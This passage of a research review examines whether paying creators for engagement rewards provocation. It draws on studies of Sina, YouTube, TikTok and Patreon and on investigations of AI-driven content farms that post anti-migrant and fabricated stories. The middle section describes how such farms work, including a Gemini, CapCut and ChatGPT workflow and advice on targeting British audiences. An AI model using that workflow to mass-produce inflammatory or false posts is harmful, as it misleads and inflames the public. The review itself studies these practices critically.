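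About half of the move towards popular topics went to the stock market (2.4 points), salacious content (2.6) and celebrities (1.6). Participants' salacious posting rose by close to half, though this result is less certain than the overall one. Sun and Zhu calculated how much an unmeasured difference between the groups would have to multiply the odds of joining before an effect could be due to chance. The factor was 3.2 for popular topics and 1.6 for salacious content.

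Participants also put more work into their posts, which became longer and contained more pictures. Readers bookmarked these posts more often, even though bloggers could not see who had bookmarked them and return the favour. The changes did not fade in the months after people enrolled.

Sina's bloggers moved towards whatever drew views, as the learning loop predicts. We do not know how far they would have moved towards anger, because China generally did not allow politically controversial posts. Salacious posts may offend some readers, but people can read about shares and film stars without hostility.

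### More room for advertisements on YouTube

YouTube creators moved in the opposite direction when they became able to show more advertisements. *Advertising and Content Differentiation* (Kerkhof, 2021) traces the change to a rule that few of them had noticed. Videos shorter than ten minutes could have one advertising break, while longer videos could have any number. In November 2015 YouTube released a new editing tool that made the rule obvious, and videos just over ten minutes became more common.

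Kerkhof studied 10,599 German creators who showed advertisements and whose videos had typically been shorter than ten minutes. About 2,500 of them clearly increased their share of videos between ten and fourteen minutes long, which allowed them to include more ad breaks. A video counted as mainstream if it had a keyword from the top 1% by views for that month and category. A simple comparison of these 2,500 creators with the rest showed almost no effect on mainstream content.

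That comparison could mislead, because the creators keenest on money may have been the most likely both to lengthen their videos and to choose popular subjects. Kerkhof therefore used how long each creator's videos had been before the tool appeared. Someone who usually made nine-minute videos could reach ten minutes more easily than someone who made three-minute ones, for reasons that probably had little to do with greed. The calculation has two parts:

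- Each extra minute of earlier video length made a creator 2.9 percentage points more likely to gain the option of more breaks.
- Each extra minute also lowered the chance that a later video was mainstream by 0.6 points.

If earlier length mattered only because it made the extra breaks easier to get, the effect of gaining the option is the second number divided by the first: 0.6 ÷ 2.9 ≈ 0.2, or about 20 points. This is a large drop from the starting level of 44.8%. However, this method also counts anything else that changed when a creator went from nine-minute to eleven-minute videos as an effect of advertising. For example, some subjects may suit a longer format.

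Creators mostly added other subjects rather than abandoning popular ones. Those who gained the option to include more ad breaks uploaded about two more videos a month, while their mainstream uploads fell by only about 0.15. The effect came from creators with at least 1,000 subscribers, who could expect to earn enough from the extra ads to justify the effort. Videos with more ad breaks got more views but fewer likes per view.

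### Why the two results differ

Kerkhof's explanation is that viewers see advertisements as a nuisance they accept in exchange for content. On Sina, the advertisement was a small window in the corner of the page that disappeared within two or three seconds, so readers had little reason to leave. On YouTube, advertisements interrupted the video. A viewer tired of them could easily find another video on a mainstream subject, but might put up with them for a subject that few other videos covered.

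Being able to add more advertising breaks can change which video a creator is better off making. Suppose a mainstream video attracts 1,000 viewers and a niche one 700. If each viewer sees one advertisement, the mainstream video is the better choice because it shows more advertisements. Now suppose each video has three breaks, which drive away 60% of the mainstream audience but only 10% of the niche one. The niche video is now the better choice because it shows 630 × 3 = 1,890 advertisements and the mainstream one shows 400 × 3 = 1,200. Kerkhof found some support for this account. Creators who gained the option to add breaks moved away from subjects that many others covered, and their audiences became more stable.

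The studies also measured different changes in pay. Sina's bloggers went from earning nothing to earning money for each view. The creators Kerkhof studied already earned money from views, but the number of advertisements they could show each viewer changed. The Sina study is therefore the better guide to what happens when a platform starts paying for engagement.

X and Facebook probably resemble Sina in this respect too. A creator on X cannot earn more by adding advertisements to a post, so there are no extra ads to drive readers away and the creator has no reason to avoid competitors by moving into a niche.

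Neither result shows whether pay makes people more provocative. A niche video can be a guide to repairing clocks or a rant about a neighbouring country, and Kerkhof's measure would not distinguish between them. Kerkhof also left out the "News & Politics" category, where much of the angry content would be, because YouTube had removed advertisements from many of those videos.

### When YouTube stopped paying small creators

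YouTube removed those advertisements after many major advertisers withdrew in 2017. They had discovered that their advertisements were running beside extremist and other offensive videos. Creators called the resulting loss of income the "Adpocalypse". In early 2018 YouTube tightened its rules and stopped paying creators with fewer than 1,000 subscribers.

*Platform Partnership Programs and Content Supply* (Abou El-Komboz, Kerkhof and Loh, 2023) used a regression discontinuity to compare German creators just above and just below the 1,000-subscriber cutoff for payouts. Channels this close to the cutoff probably differ little except in whether they kept their payouts. Creators who lost their payouts then uploaded less often, and their videos became less varied and lower in quality.

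This is good evidence that payouts keep people posting. By affecting who keeps posting, the learning loop can change a platform's content even if no individual changes. However, the researchers did not measure provocation, so it is unclear whether the creators who cut back were angrier or milder than the rest.

Lost income may not have been the only reason creators reacted. Kerkhof cites an anecdotal rate of $3 to $5 per 1,000 views for each advertisement. At that rate, a channel with 5,000 views a month and one advertisement per video would earn $15 to $25 a month. Creators also lost the status of being a YouTube partner. Abou El-Komboz and colleagues argue that lost income cannot explain why some kinds of creator reacted more strongly than others, and suggest that status and attachment to the platform mattered too. People may also react more strongly to losing a payment than to gaining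 one, so starting a payment scheme might not have the opposite effect of ending one.

### Longer videos on TikTok, but no more conspiracy theories

TikTok's Creativity Program, the forerunner of its current rewards scheme, began in the United States on May 3, 2023, and paid only for videos longer than a minute. *Conspiracy Theories and Where to Find Them on TikTok* (Corso, Pierri and de Francisci Morales, 2025) compared about 10,000 random American videos from the month before with another 10,000 from the month after. The share longer than a minute rose from 0.39% to 1.03%. As with YouTube's ten-minute rule, creators seem to have made longer videos to qualify for payment.

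Creators do not seem to have posted more conspiracy theories. The researchers searched a separate collection of 1.5 million long videos posted from 2021 to 2023. They started with ten unmistakable terms, such as "illuminati" and "reptilians", found other hashtags used in similar contexts, and checked each hashtag by watching sample videos. They found 1,363 conspiracy videos. The share of such videos in the collection peaked at about 0.2% in 2021, then fell to around 0.1% and stayed there after the programme began.

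This is fairly weak evidence against the idea that any payout will fill a platform with sensational falsehoods. Corso and colleagues describe their analysis as correlational, because other things may have changed on TikTok at the same time and no group of creators was unaffected by the programme. The collection contained an average of only 38 conspiracy videos a month, too few to reveal a modest change. The method also relied on hashtags, and creators hoping to be paid might have left out the ones that would attract a moderator's attention. Finally, counting conspiracy videos doesn't show what happened to inflammatory videos on other subjects.

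### Do advertisers hold provocation back?

The main objection to the idea that payouts reward provocation is that most companies don't want their products next to hateful material. If advertisers supply the money, a creator who goes too far may keep the audience but lose the income. This objection is based on the Adpocalypse of 2017, when YouTube introduced automated checks that removed ads from videos about tragedy, conflict and sensitive social issues. Kerkhof notes that many creators reported losing more than half their income.

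Andres, Rossi and Tremblay (2023), in *YouTube “Adpocalypse”*, examined what creators did next. Many YouTube creators also use Patreon, where fans pay a monthly subscription for extra material. Patreon carries no advertisements and has looser rules. The researchers compared video creators who used both sites with creators who used Patreon but never YouTube, from August 2017 to August 2018. YouTube's stricter rules affected only the first group, so a difference that appeared between the groups after January 2018 would probably be due to those rules.

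Andres and colleagues first worked out in a simple model what to expect. A creator has a fixed amount of effort to divide between the sites. Each unit of effort on YouTube earns *r*. On Patreon, the first unit earns close to ρ and each further unit earns a little less, because the creator starts with the most profitable offers. The creator does best by adding work on Patreon until the next unit would earn no more there than on YouTube, which happens when

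effort on Patreon = ρ − *r*

If ρ is 10 and stricter rules lower *r* from 8 to 6, effort on Patreon doubles from 2 to 4. In the model, creators also have a natural level of toxicity that suits them and their audience, and they incur a penalty for departing from it. Under strict rules, creators benefit from being milder on YouTube, while nothing on Patreon discourages toxicity. The model therefore predicts that toxicity will fall on YouTube and rise on Patreon.

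On Patreon, the results matched the prediction. Creators on both sites posted more material for subscribers, gained more subscribers and received more likes. The titles of their subscriber-only posts also became more toxic, according to a classifier. This suggests that advertisers' standards had been restraining some creators, or at least that creators moved their rougher material to a place where those standards didn't apply.

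The evidence is limited because a title can be mild when the video is vicious. The data also came from Patreon, so a fall in toxicity on YouTube is only a prediction. It is unclear whether toxicity fell overall, though fewer people presumably saw posts that were open only to subscribers. Still, the result shows that removing advertisers does not remove the reward for toxicity, since fans may be happy to pay for it directly.

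*The Monetisation of Toxicity* (Bertaglia, Goanta and Iamnitchi, 2024), a study of notorious YouTube channels, seems to offer more support for the objection. It covers 16,349 videos and more than 105 million comments from 20 channels, including Logan Paul's and James Charles's, that people had discussed on two Reddit forums about internet drama. Videos with more toxic comments had more comments overall but fewer likes, and no clear difference in views. They also had fewer signs of making money, and Bertaglia and colleagues concluded that controversy might not be a good way to earn more.

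Those signs were links and keywords in the video descriptions, pointing to merchandise, sponsors, affiliate sales, subscriptions or donations. They did not include YouTube's advertising payouts, which outsiders cannot see, so the study shows little about whether advertisers withdrew from toxic videos or YouTube paid less for them. The researchers also scored viewers' comments, not the videos. A harmless video can attract abusive comments years later if its maker is caught in a scandal, and the links in its description may date from before then.

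The sample also limits the conclusion. One small channel, lil lunchbox, had by far the most toxic comments but showed signs of making money on only 11% of its videos, and the researchers warn that such channels could have influenced the result. Eight of the 20 channels showed these signs on more than 90% of their videos, so notoriety evidently did not stop those creators from selling things.

The lack of a link between hostile comments and views is more relevant to payouts. If posts with hostile comments don't tend to get more views, a creator paid by the view gains nothing from the hostility, though one paid for replies might.

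Advertisers' influence also has limits that these studies do not test. Their standards catch slurs, violence and sensitive news more easily than a post like Lefkowitz's about the cancelled date. YouTube's 1,000-subscriber rule had nothing to do with tone, so it would exclude a quiet beginner but not a successful provocateur. Platforms have mixed incentives too. In an experiment by Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues, hiding toxic posts reduced how many ads Facebook users saw.

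Advertisers have the most influence where payouts depend on advertising revenue, as they do on YouTube. Once X began paying creators out of subscriptions, a brand that objected to a post could still stop advertising on X, but that would not directly reduce the author's earnings.

### When hostile reactions become worth having

Without a payout, hostile reactions discourage many people from posting. *Spiral of Silence* (Bao and Liu, 2025) models this mathematically, mainly to study how removing toxic posts affects what everyone else writes. One version of the model assumes that some people enjoy hostile responses, as psychologists have found that some internet trolls do.

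In the model, users belong to one of two political camps, and each is by nature either toxic or civil. Readers dislike toxicity and dislike posts from the other camp. A user decides whether to post by weighing

value of posting = *S* × *R* × (likes + ω × dislikes) + personal motive

where *S* is the chance that the post survives moderation and *R* is its reach, which shrinks as other people post more. Likes and dislikes are the probabilities that a reader reacts in each way, and they stand for approving and hostile reactions of every kind, including comments. The weight ω (omega) is what a hostile reaction is worth to the author. For most people it is negative. The personal motive varies at random between −1 and 1, and people post if the total is above zero.

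Under Bao and Liu's formulas, toxic users post more if they enjoy dislikes, even when the audience is equally hostile. As a hypothetical example, suppose the camps are equal in size, readers care equally about politics and toxicity, a fifth of users are toxic, and the platform removes nothing. A toxic post then has a 12.5% chance of a like from the average reader and a 62.5% chance of a dislike. If a dislike hurts as much as a like pleases (ω = −1), the reactions are worth 0.125 − 0.625 = −0.5, and about 37% of toxic users post. If toxic users enjoy a dislike as much as a like (ω = 1), the reactions are worth 0.125 + 0.625 = 0.75, and about 67% post.

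Bao and Liu show that this holds generally in their model, where more toxic content survives when toxic users value negative engagement. They attribute that preference to personality, but a payout could have a similar effect on people who don't enjoy trolling, because a platform that pays for replies or views makes each hostile reaction worth money. In the model's terms, the money raises ω. An upsetting insult is easier to put up with when it brings in a little money, and for someone like Lefkowitz ω may already be positive.

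That application goes beyond what Bao and Liu claim. Their model leaves out advertising and treats toxicity as a fixed trait, so it can show toxic people posting more but not civil people becoming toxic. It also contains no data on how much money would offset the unpleasantness of being hated. X pays $8.50 per million verified impressions, which may be too little to offset it for most people.

### What a study of X would need

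None of these studies covers X, where creators have been most open about using provocation to earn money. A before-and-after comparison would not be enough, because X's ranking algorithm, moderation and user base also changed during the same period. Comparing creators who joined the scheme with those who didn't would have the problem Sun and Zhu faced, because people who already enjoyed provoking others may have been the most eager to join.

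X's requirement of 500 verified followers allows a better comparison. Researchers could compare accounts that were just above the threshold when X announced the rule with accounts that were just below it, following both groups from several months before the announcement. They would need to group accounts by their follower counts at the announcement because some people may have become provocative afterward to reach 500. Both groups would have had similar audiences and faced the same ranking algorithm, so a gap in tone that appeared only after payments began would suggest that the money caused it. However, accounts this small might earn too little to change what they post, and the result might not apply to the large accounts that most people see.

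X could get a clearer answer by choosing at random which newly eligible creators to pay immediately and which to pay a few months later. Researchers would need to score every post separately for anger, toxicity and falsehood, and record how many people saw it and how they reacted. They could use views and likes to tell whether the paid group had changed its tone because of the money or because its posts were getting more attention. They could also count each person's posts to tell whether individuals had changed or the provocative ones had become more active. Only X holds the payment records, and because the original programme has closed, a study of it would have to rely on past data.

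## How do content farms use AI to chase payouts?

A content farm produces posts or pages in bulk to earn money from the attention they draw. Its operators can run a hundred pages under invented names, try something different on each and abandon the ones that fail, while someone like Lefkowitz has only one account and one reputation to experiment with.

One of the best-documented farms ran from Sri Lanka and aimed at Britain. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which researches extremism, investigated it with the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British newsroom. ISD's *Hate for profit* (2025) counted 89 Facebook pages with 1.47 million followers and 39 groups with 150,000 members. More than 90% of them carried mostly very hostile posts about migration to the UK. Some called migrants "invaders", and one video falsely claimed that the prime minister, Keir Starmer, had resigned.

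The Tamil Guardian's *Sri Lankan influencer cashes in on UK anti-migrant disinformation* links the network to Geeth Sooriyapura, who taught an online course in making money from Facebook and calls himself a "Facebook ads king". His teaching videos showed some of the network's pages on screen and explain much about how it worked.

### The working cycle

The operator first chooses an audience. Sooriyapura tells his students to pick profitable countries, where many people are active on Facebook, according to DeSmog's *Sri Lankan ‘Grifters’ Pumping Out AI ‘Energy Policy Rage Bait’* (2026). Facebook's pay rates vary by viewers' region, so a British view presumably earns more than a Sri Lankan one. IBTimes UK's *The Rise of AI-Generated Hate* reported that he steered students towards the UK and described immigration as a strong trigger for interaction. He told the Bureau that he targets old people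 "because they are the ones who don't like immigrants".

The pages then have to look British. Those in the network used patriotic slogans and gave addresses that mostly belonged to unrelated businesses. DeSmog rang the phone numbers on a group of similar pages and found that the people and businesses had not agreed to have their numbers used. The disguise was often unconvincing, with captions that misused the verb "to be" and asked readers to "fallow" the page, but the audience kept growing.

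Content farms then pick a current grievance to post about. Sooriyapura taught that political niches have the best chance of going viral quickly, and he showed students how to find trending news topics with ChatGPT. On September 13, 2025, the far-right activist Tommy Robinson held an anti-migrant rally called Unite the Kingdom. A video from the rally, captioned "Britain is awake", became the network's most viewed post, with 8.3 million views.

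After the American-Israeli war on Iran raised energy prices in 2026, DeSmog found 13 pages and groups posting AI-generated content about British fuel. One post showed a picture of a crowded petrol station and asked whether the UK should produce its own fuel again. Such a question contains no claim that a fact-checker could rate false, and most drivers have an answer. The posts DeSmog reviewed drew at least 64,000 likes and 13,000 comments. People in Sri Lanka managed at least four of the accounts. One of the pages had appeared in a tutorial by Sooriyapura, who denied being responsible for the pages.

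The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *The devout Muslim making a living from Islamophobic AI slop* (2026) describes how operators make the posts. It concerns a man in Pakistan whose Facebook page, Britain Today, had 192,000 followers. One of his videos drew around 400,000 views on Facebook and Instagram. It showed an AI-generated Starmer in Islamic dress praising "violent Muslim immigrants". The man said he had learned the work by paying other creators and watching tutorials, and he sent the reporters an example. The creator in that tutorial takes three steps:

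1. He searches for trending news with Google's chatbot, Gemini, and copies a summary of the latest on the war.
2. He pastes the summary into CapCut, a video editor from TikTok's parent company, which generates a video from the text.
3. He uses ChatGPT to make a thumbnail, the still picture that people see before they press play.

An operator can do all this without understanding the script. The owner of Britain Today told the Bureau, in Urdu, that his English was poor and that he hadn't known what his videos said. The reporters doubted that he had missed the many visual clues.

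These farms also posted content that wasn't made with AI. The Sri Lankan network's biggest success came from a real rally, and the Pakistani creator also copied protest videos from X and TikTok. Sooriyapura claims that AI-generated reels, Facebook's short videos, go viral up to ten times faster than other content, but ISD gives no figures to support this. The network's most popular AI image received 123,000 likes. It showed soldiers on the cliffs of Dover, with a question about whether the military should "secure the borders".

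Operators then publish across many pages. In the Sri Lankan network, pages followed each other and coordinated their comments, and 56 of them ran advertisements on Meta's platforms. Some were older pages that had changed theme, including one for a Mexican church that suddenly switched to anti-migrant AI posts. Losing a page matters less when operators have many, and having many also helps them find a viral post sooner. If one post in 200 goes viral, a creator who posts once a day would wait an average of 200 days for a viral post, while a network of 89 pages that each publish a different post every day would average one every two or three days. The other pages can then copy it.

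After publishing, the operators check how their posts perform. On the day of Robinson's rally, the Sri Lankan operator asked the collaborators who managed his "UK pages" to report their reach, and remarked on getting 10,000 likes within an hour or two.

The last step is to repeat what worked, though the evidence for this is less direct. Many of the network's older pages switched to British politics or migration in the three months before ISD finished collecting data, which would fit with operators copying their successes. According to the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's newsletter, the Pakistani creator found that Islamophobic content performed well and kept posting it. He told the reporters, "I just knew that I was getting views and what else do I want?" But neither investigation had a farm's own records of what it tried and dropped. Operators may also have learned from a course that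 immigration pays, without testing anything themselves.

### Evidence that the motive was money

ISD concluded that the Sri Lankan operation seemed to exist purely for profit. Its operator sold training on monetising political content, and in his lessons he treated politics as one niche among others. Some of the pages occasionally shared pro-immigration posts, which a committed opponent of immigration would have had little reason to do.

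Operators elsewhere have been just as flexible. The owner of Britain Today is a devout Muslim who also ran accounts that shared verses from the Quran. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Profiteers are exploiting US conspiracies and hate to make millions* (2024) describes Red First, an online shop that advertised T-shirts with misogynistic insults to Kamala Harris before the 2024 American election. It also posted content in her favour a few times. Red First made its money from merchandise, so people were already using political hostility to attract customers without platform payouts.

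Operators' accounts of their earnings are harder to assess. Sooriyapura claims to have made $300,000 from his network of pages, but he also sells courses, and a large figure helps to sell them. The Pakistani creator said Britain Today's Facebook page alone earned him around $1,500 a month, or $18,000 a year, which is more than four times What To Fix's estimated average for 2023. He said he taught others for free, so he had less reason to exaggerate.

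The highest monthly figure comes from a Mississippi creator. In *Content Creator's AI-Generated Facebook Posts Rake In $10K-Plus A Month* (Michelle, 2026), he says he earns more than $10,000 a month from fictional posts that he creates with AI to spark outrage. Reporters are more likely to write about high earners, so these cases are probably a poor guide to what a typical student of the courses can expect to earn.

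### Meta's limit on immigration content

Meta's own rules should have made the Sri Lankan network less profitable. Content that treats immigration in a polarising or inflammatory way "may face reduced or restricted monetisation" under those rules. ISD judged that Meta enforced the rules poorly, since the network had built its audience on such content while its operator taught people to use Meta's payment scheme.

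That judgment is reasonable, but outsiders can't fully check it, because only Meta and the page's owner would know if Meta had cut the pay for a post and left it online. ISD had firmer evidence about other rules. It found no AI labels on the network's realistic AI images, although Facebook's policy requires them. Meta's ad library also contained political ads from the network that appeared to break Meta's rules, including one that showed Starmer and the mayor of London, Sadiq Khan, in prison uniforms.

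Several removals came only after outsiders complained. Meta deleted Britain Today after the Bureau flagged it, and Facebook removed the fuel pages that DeSmog identified, but similar ones then appeared. In May 2026, Sri Lanka's Daily Mirror (2026) summarised a BBC investigation that found dozens more linked accounts. One of them, a page called "Great British People", claimed to be based in Yorkshire but reportedly had an operator in Sri Lanka. Its video of an elderly man crying over his pension had more than 1.3 million views. A month later, Euronews' *Banned but still paid* (2026) reported that disinformation accounts were still making money on Facebook.

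The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *New AI video tools are fuelling violent racism on TikTok* (2025) found AI-generated videos with almost 8.5 million views that broke TikTok's rules on violence and hate speech. In one, someone threatened migrants' boats with a rocket launcher. Some creators of racist AI videos were earning money through TikTok.

### Farms that earn from other websites

Many content farms on Facebook use its feed to find readers and send them to outside websites that earn money from advertisements, so they don't depend on Facebook's payouts. This method is older than current AI tools. In 2016, Macedonian teenagers used eye-catching false news on Facebook to draw readers to websites that earned money through Google AdSense, a service that places advertisements on other people's sites.

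*Facebook's News Slop Economy* (Lavigne, Desblancs-Patel and colleagues, 2026) identified 340 Facebook pages, mostly operated from Vietnam, that posted AI-generated stories about politics, celebrities and sport for readers in Canada, the United States, Britain and other European countries. The pages had published 355,296 posts since 2025, including 3,919 on one day in May 2026. The posts drew more than 95 million reactions, comments and shares, or about 270 each. That average is modest compared with the Sri Lankan network's most popular posts, but these pages published over a thousand posts each on average.

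The researchers checked 5,894 posts from the pages that covered Canadian news and found that 54% were false or unsupported. A typical post took a real topic and added an invented quotation, statistic or dramatic story. A Canadian Press report in Le Journal de Joliette (2026) described all roughly 355,000 posts as fake news, far more than the researchers checked. The 54% figure measures falsehood and does not show how many posts were inflammatory.

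The network reused one template for different public figures, including politicians from opposing parties. Other pages run from Vietnam seem to have done much the same. In *Celebrity slop*, Silverman (2025) reported a hoax in which the American talk-show host Stephen Colbert had adopted "abandoned" twins. In its later investigation *Revealed*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact found a story in which Nigel Farage, leader of the right-wing party Reform UK, had saved abandoned baby twins. Someone trying to influence an election would probably care more about which politician got the credit. Lavigne and colleagues also concluded that the network's motive was commercial.

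The fabricated news sites got their money from advertisers, most of whom had no idea where their ads appeared. Automated systems, including Google's, placed the ads, and Canadian companies and public bodies were among the advertisers.

A Belgian and Dutch investigation found a larger group of more than 750 pages, many of which appear to belong to a Vietnamese company called BeeUp. According to Lead Stories' *Good Morning Vietspam* (2026), these pages made almost a million posts in two years. It is unclear how far they overlap with the 340 in the Canadian study, so adding the totals could count some pages twice.

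The Center for the Study of Organized Hate's *Inside the Business of Monetizing American Hate From Cambodia* (2026) describes a farm that relied more on hostility. It had at least 500 Facebook pages, with 2.8 million followers, and 39 websites posing as American news outlets. The pages repeatedly used anti-Muslim and anti-immigrant posts, alongside death hoaxes and celebrity gossip, to draw readers to sites that carried AdSense advertisements.

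The table compares how four of these operations made money.

| Operation | Main material | Main income | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sri Lankan network | Anti-migrant posts | Meta payouts and course fees, going by the operator's lessons and claims | ISD |
| Britain Today | Anti-Muslim videos and memes | Meta payouts, according to its owner | Bureau of Investigative Journalism |
| 340 pages, mostly run from Vietnam | Invented stories about politics, celebrities and sport | Advertisements on outside websites | Lavigne and colleagues |
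| 500 pages linked to Cambodia | Political and anti-Muslim bait, gossip, death hoaxes | Advertisements on outside websites | Center for the Study of Organized Hate |

Content farms can make money from platform payments and from website advertising. *The Repost #10* (2026), from RMIT, an Australian university, describes accounts that posted fake stories about Australian public figures. Some appeared to use Meta's payment scheme, but more linked to fake news sites with advertisements.

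The two kinds of income reward somewhat different posts. A payout for views depends on people seeing a post on Facebook, while a website earns money only when they leave Facebook to visit it. Suppose an angry picture reaches 200,000 people and 0.5% of them follow its link, while a hoax that breaks off mid-story reaches 100,000 and 3% follow the link. The picture would earn twice as much if Facebook paid by the view. But the hoax would send 3,000 visitors to the website, compared with the picture's 1,000, and so earn three times as much there. This may be why the Cambodian pages often used headlines that stopped before the important part.

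It also means that Meta could stop paying for inflammatory posts without cutting off the income of farms like the Vietnamese one. To cut off that income, Meta would have to limit the farms' reach, or Google and the other advertising companies would have to stop placing ads on their sites.

### Log cabins, first cakes and kind politicians

Many farms have built large followings without inflammatory content. In *How spammers and scammers leverage AI-generated images on Facebook for audience growth*, DiResta and Goldstein (2024) studied 125 Facebook pages that had each posted at least 50 AI-generated images. Half of the pages had more than 81,000 followers. The most common subjects were houses and cabins, which appeared on 43 pages, followed by children (28), wood carvings (19) and Jesus (13).

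Some of these posts were sentimental and others were odd. One page posted a picture of Jesus as a crab, worshipped by other crabs, with the caption "Made it with my own hands!" and received 209,000 reactions. Posts with pictures of cakes said the cake was the maker's first and asked for "marks". They collected more than a million interactions in about four months. Many people believed the pictures were real and left kind comments, including congratulations to an AI-generated child on an AI-generated painting. An AI-generated picture of a kitchen got 40 million views in the third quarter of 2023, nearly five times as many as the Sri Lankan network's most-viewed post.

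These farms went through much the same cycle as the later political ones. Pages that existed before AI image generators became widely available seem to have posted more often once they had them, and to have switched from links to attention-grabbing pictures. Fifty of the 125 pages had changed their names, often after covering an entirely different subject. One had belonged to a touring band, whose booking agent said someone had hacked it. It had about 9,400 followers before the name change and gained around 300,000 in the following week.

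The spam pages in this study mostly sent readers to outside websites, so their success does not directly show what platform payouts reward. 404 Media's *Where Facebook's AI Slop Comes From* is more relevant because it found that Facebook was paying creators in India, Vietnam and the Philippines for bizarre AI spam. The creators had learned to make it from YouTube influencers and guides sold on Telegram. One Indian instructor discussed an image of a skeletal old man being eaten by hundreds of bugs. People might react to that image with pity or disgust, but it doesn't show an opponent they could be angry with.

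Content farms that post about politics still use gentler material. Full Fact recorded more than 380,000 reactions to just over 100 posts in 2026, most of them heartwarming fictions about British politicians. In one invented story, Farage and his partner bought a failing shelter and rescued 47 dogs. It drew 40,000 "like" and "love" reactions and more than 4,000 comments, many of them admiring. Ten of the 11 pages involved had at least one manager who appeared to be in Vietnam. Many linked to outside pages with advertisements, and Meta did not say whether any were in its payment scheme. Martin Innes, a researcher at Cardiff University, told Full Fact that the emotional tone of such posts was "just a way of trying to secure views".

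These cases suggest that paying for engagement doesn't select for anger in particular. Farms seem to use whatever gets a strong reaction from a chosen audience at little cost, whether that is resentment of migrants, pity for an old man or affection for a politician. A single network can use several approaches at once. The Belgian and Dutch pages ran family stories and soap-opera gossip, but also falsely announced celebrity deaths and sometimes posted about politics.

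None of these investigations shows how common the angry version is. ISD found its first pages while monitoring hate speech against migrants and then followed their connections, so it was likely to find a hostile network. DiResta and Goldstein found some of theirs through repeated captions such as the one on the crab, which would lead them to sentimental pages. A fair estimate would need a random sample of the pages that Meta pays, with the amount each post earned, and Meta has not published such a sample.

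## How much does AI strengthen the pull towards provocation?

Content farms existed before AI, but AI could strengthen the pull towards provocation in three ways. It makes posts cheaper to produce, so posts that earn very little become worth making. It lets operators produce many versions of a post and keep whichever does best. It also lets them write for people whose language they barely know. Lower costs and translation mainly increase the number of posts. Choosing among versions can also make posts more provocative, but only if provocative versions do better.

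### Cheaper posts

A post is worth making for the payout if this is above zero:

profit = payout rate × qualifying views − production cost

Techpoint Africa reported a rate of $8.50 per million verified impressions on X, so 10,000 verified impressions bring in 8.5 cents. Suppose someone spends 15 minutes on a post and values their time at $2 an hour. The post costs them 50 cents and needs about 59,000 verified impressions to break even. If AI cuts the cost to 2 cents, the post needs about 2,400.

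AI can be worth using even if it makes posts worse. *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* (2026), a mathematical model of creators' choices, assumes that AI cuts production costs to a fraction of their previous level and may raise or lower quality. If AI posts in the example above get only 60% as many views as handmade ones, the creator still does better with AI whenever the handmade post would have earned less than $1.20. Above that, the lost revenue outweighs the value of the time saved.

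Making content easier to produce doesn't favour anger in particular, since it makes pictures of log cabins more profitable too. Provocation was always easy to produce, and AI may even remove that advantage by making other content easier. Lefkowitz's most famous post was a screenshot, so AI would have saved him almost no work. It saves much more on a realistic picture or a long invented story.

### Choosing among many versions

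Suppose an operator publishes *n* versions of a post and keeps the one that gets the most engagement. Measure each version's engagement and provocation in standard deviations from the average, and assume that the two are jointly normal (both follow a bell curve, and they are linked by a correlation *r*). A version that is 1 SD more engaging than average is then, on average, *r* SD more provocative. So for the version the operator keeps,

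expected provocation = *r* × expected maximum of *n* standard normal draws

The table gives the result for several values of *r*. The figures are illustrative, because nobody has measured *r* for a content farm's posts.

| Versions tried | Expected maximum | *r* = 0.3 | *r* = 0.1 | *r* = 0 | *r* = −0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.46 | 0.15 | 0 | −0.46 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.75 |
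| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.97 | 0.32 | 0 | −0.97 |

With *r* = 0.3 and 100 versions, the post the operator keeps is about 0.75 SD more provocative than average, above roughly 77% of the versions the operator might have made. But about a fifth of the posts kept this way would be milder than average. If *r* is zero, trying even a thousand versions doesn't change the tone. If *r* is negative, selection makes posts milder, and the effect grows as the operator tries more versions.

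The sign of *r* may depend on what the operator counts. In *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media*, Drolsbach, Demirel and Pröllochs (2025) studied 82,076 posts on X that users had flagged as misleading. Posts with a negative tone got 27% more reposts than neutral ones but 10% fewer impressions, so an operator who kept whatever earned the most impressions would move slightly away from negativity. In *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity*, Wu, Ng and colleagues (2026) found that people's more positive posts on LinkedIn got more reactions and comments. But a negative post may be sad rather than provocative, and Milli and colleagues' audit of Twitter, which measured anger directly, suggests that *r* is positive there.

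The gains from selection also shrink as *n* grows. With *r* = 0.3, going from 10 versions to 100 adds 0.29 SD of provocation, and going from 100 to 1,000 adds another 0.22. A farm that already tried dozens of posts by hand would gain less from AI than a beginner. Operators must also show each version to enough people to learn which does best, and AI can't supply the viewers.

AI may also produce versions that are too alike. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025) found that an AI writing tool on the petition site Change.org made petitions 23% more similar to one another. If three quarters of the variation in both engagement and provocation is common to all of an operator's versions, because they come from the same prompt, the selection effect halves. A hundred such versions would then raise provocation by only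 0.38 SD, less than ten independent versions would.

### Foreign audiences

Translation affects the other half of the profit condition, since it can bring more views or views that pay better. For example, before its operators adopted AI in September 2023, DC Weekly, a Russian-linked website that posed as an American news outlet, copied articles from a few partisan sites almost word for word. Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) found in *Generative propaganda* that the operators could then use stories from Russian state media that the AI had translated into English.

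Wu and colleagues also found more signs of AI in LinkedIn posts from Brazil, Pakistan and India than in those from the United States and Britain. The gaps were mostly small, and the detection program may work differently in different languages.

It is less clear that translation favours provocation. An operator who stirs up a quarrel in a distant country doesn't have to live among the people affected, which removes one reason for restraint. But operators can translate harmless stories, such as one about a rescued dog, just as easily.

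### How common is AI-made content?

Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) give the best estimate of how much of the web contains AI text, in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*. They analysed 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and corrected for errors in AI-text detectors. They estimated how often the detectors wrongly flag human writing by running them on pages archived before 2022, when almost nothing was AI-made. The share of pages with AI-written or AI-edited text is now growing by about 8 percentage points a year. It is highest, at 27.5%, on the sites that the rest of the web links to least. These may include content farms, but they also include the sites of businesses such as pizza restaurants and dog walkers.

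Estimates for social media cover narrower material:

- *Synthetic Politics* (2025) examined posts on X about the 2024 American election, using GPT-4o to identify AI images and a specially trained classifier for text.
- Livernoche, Musulan and colleagues (2025), in *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election*, ran a detector on images from X, Bluesky and Reddit.
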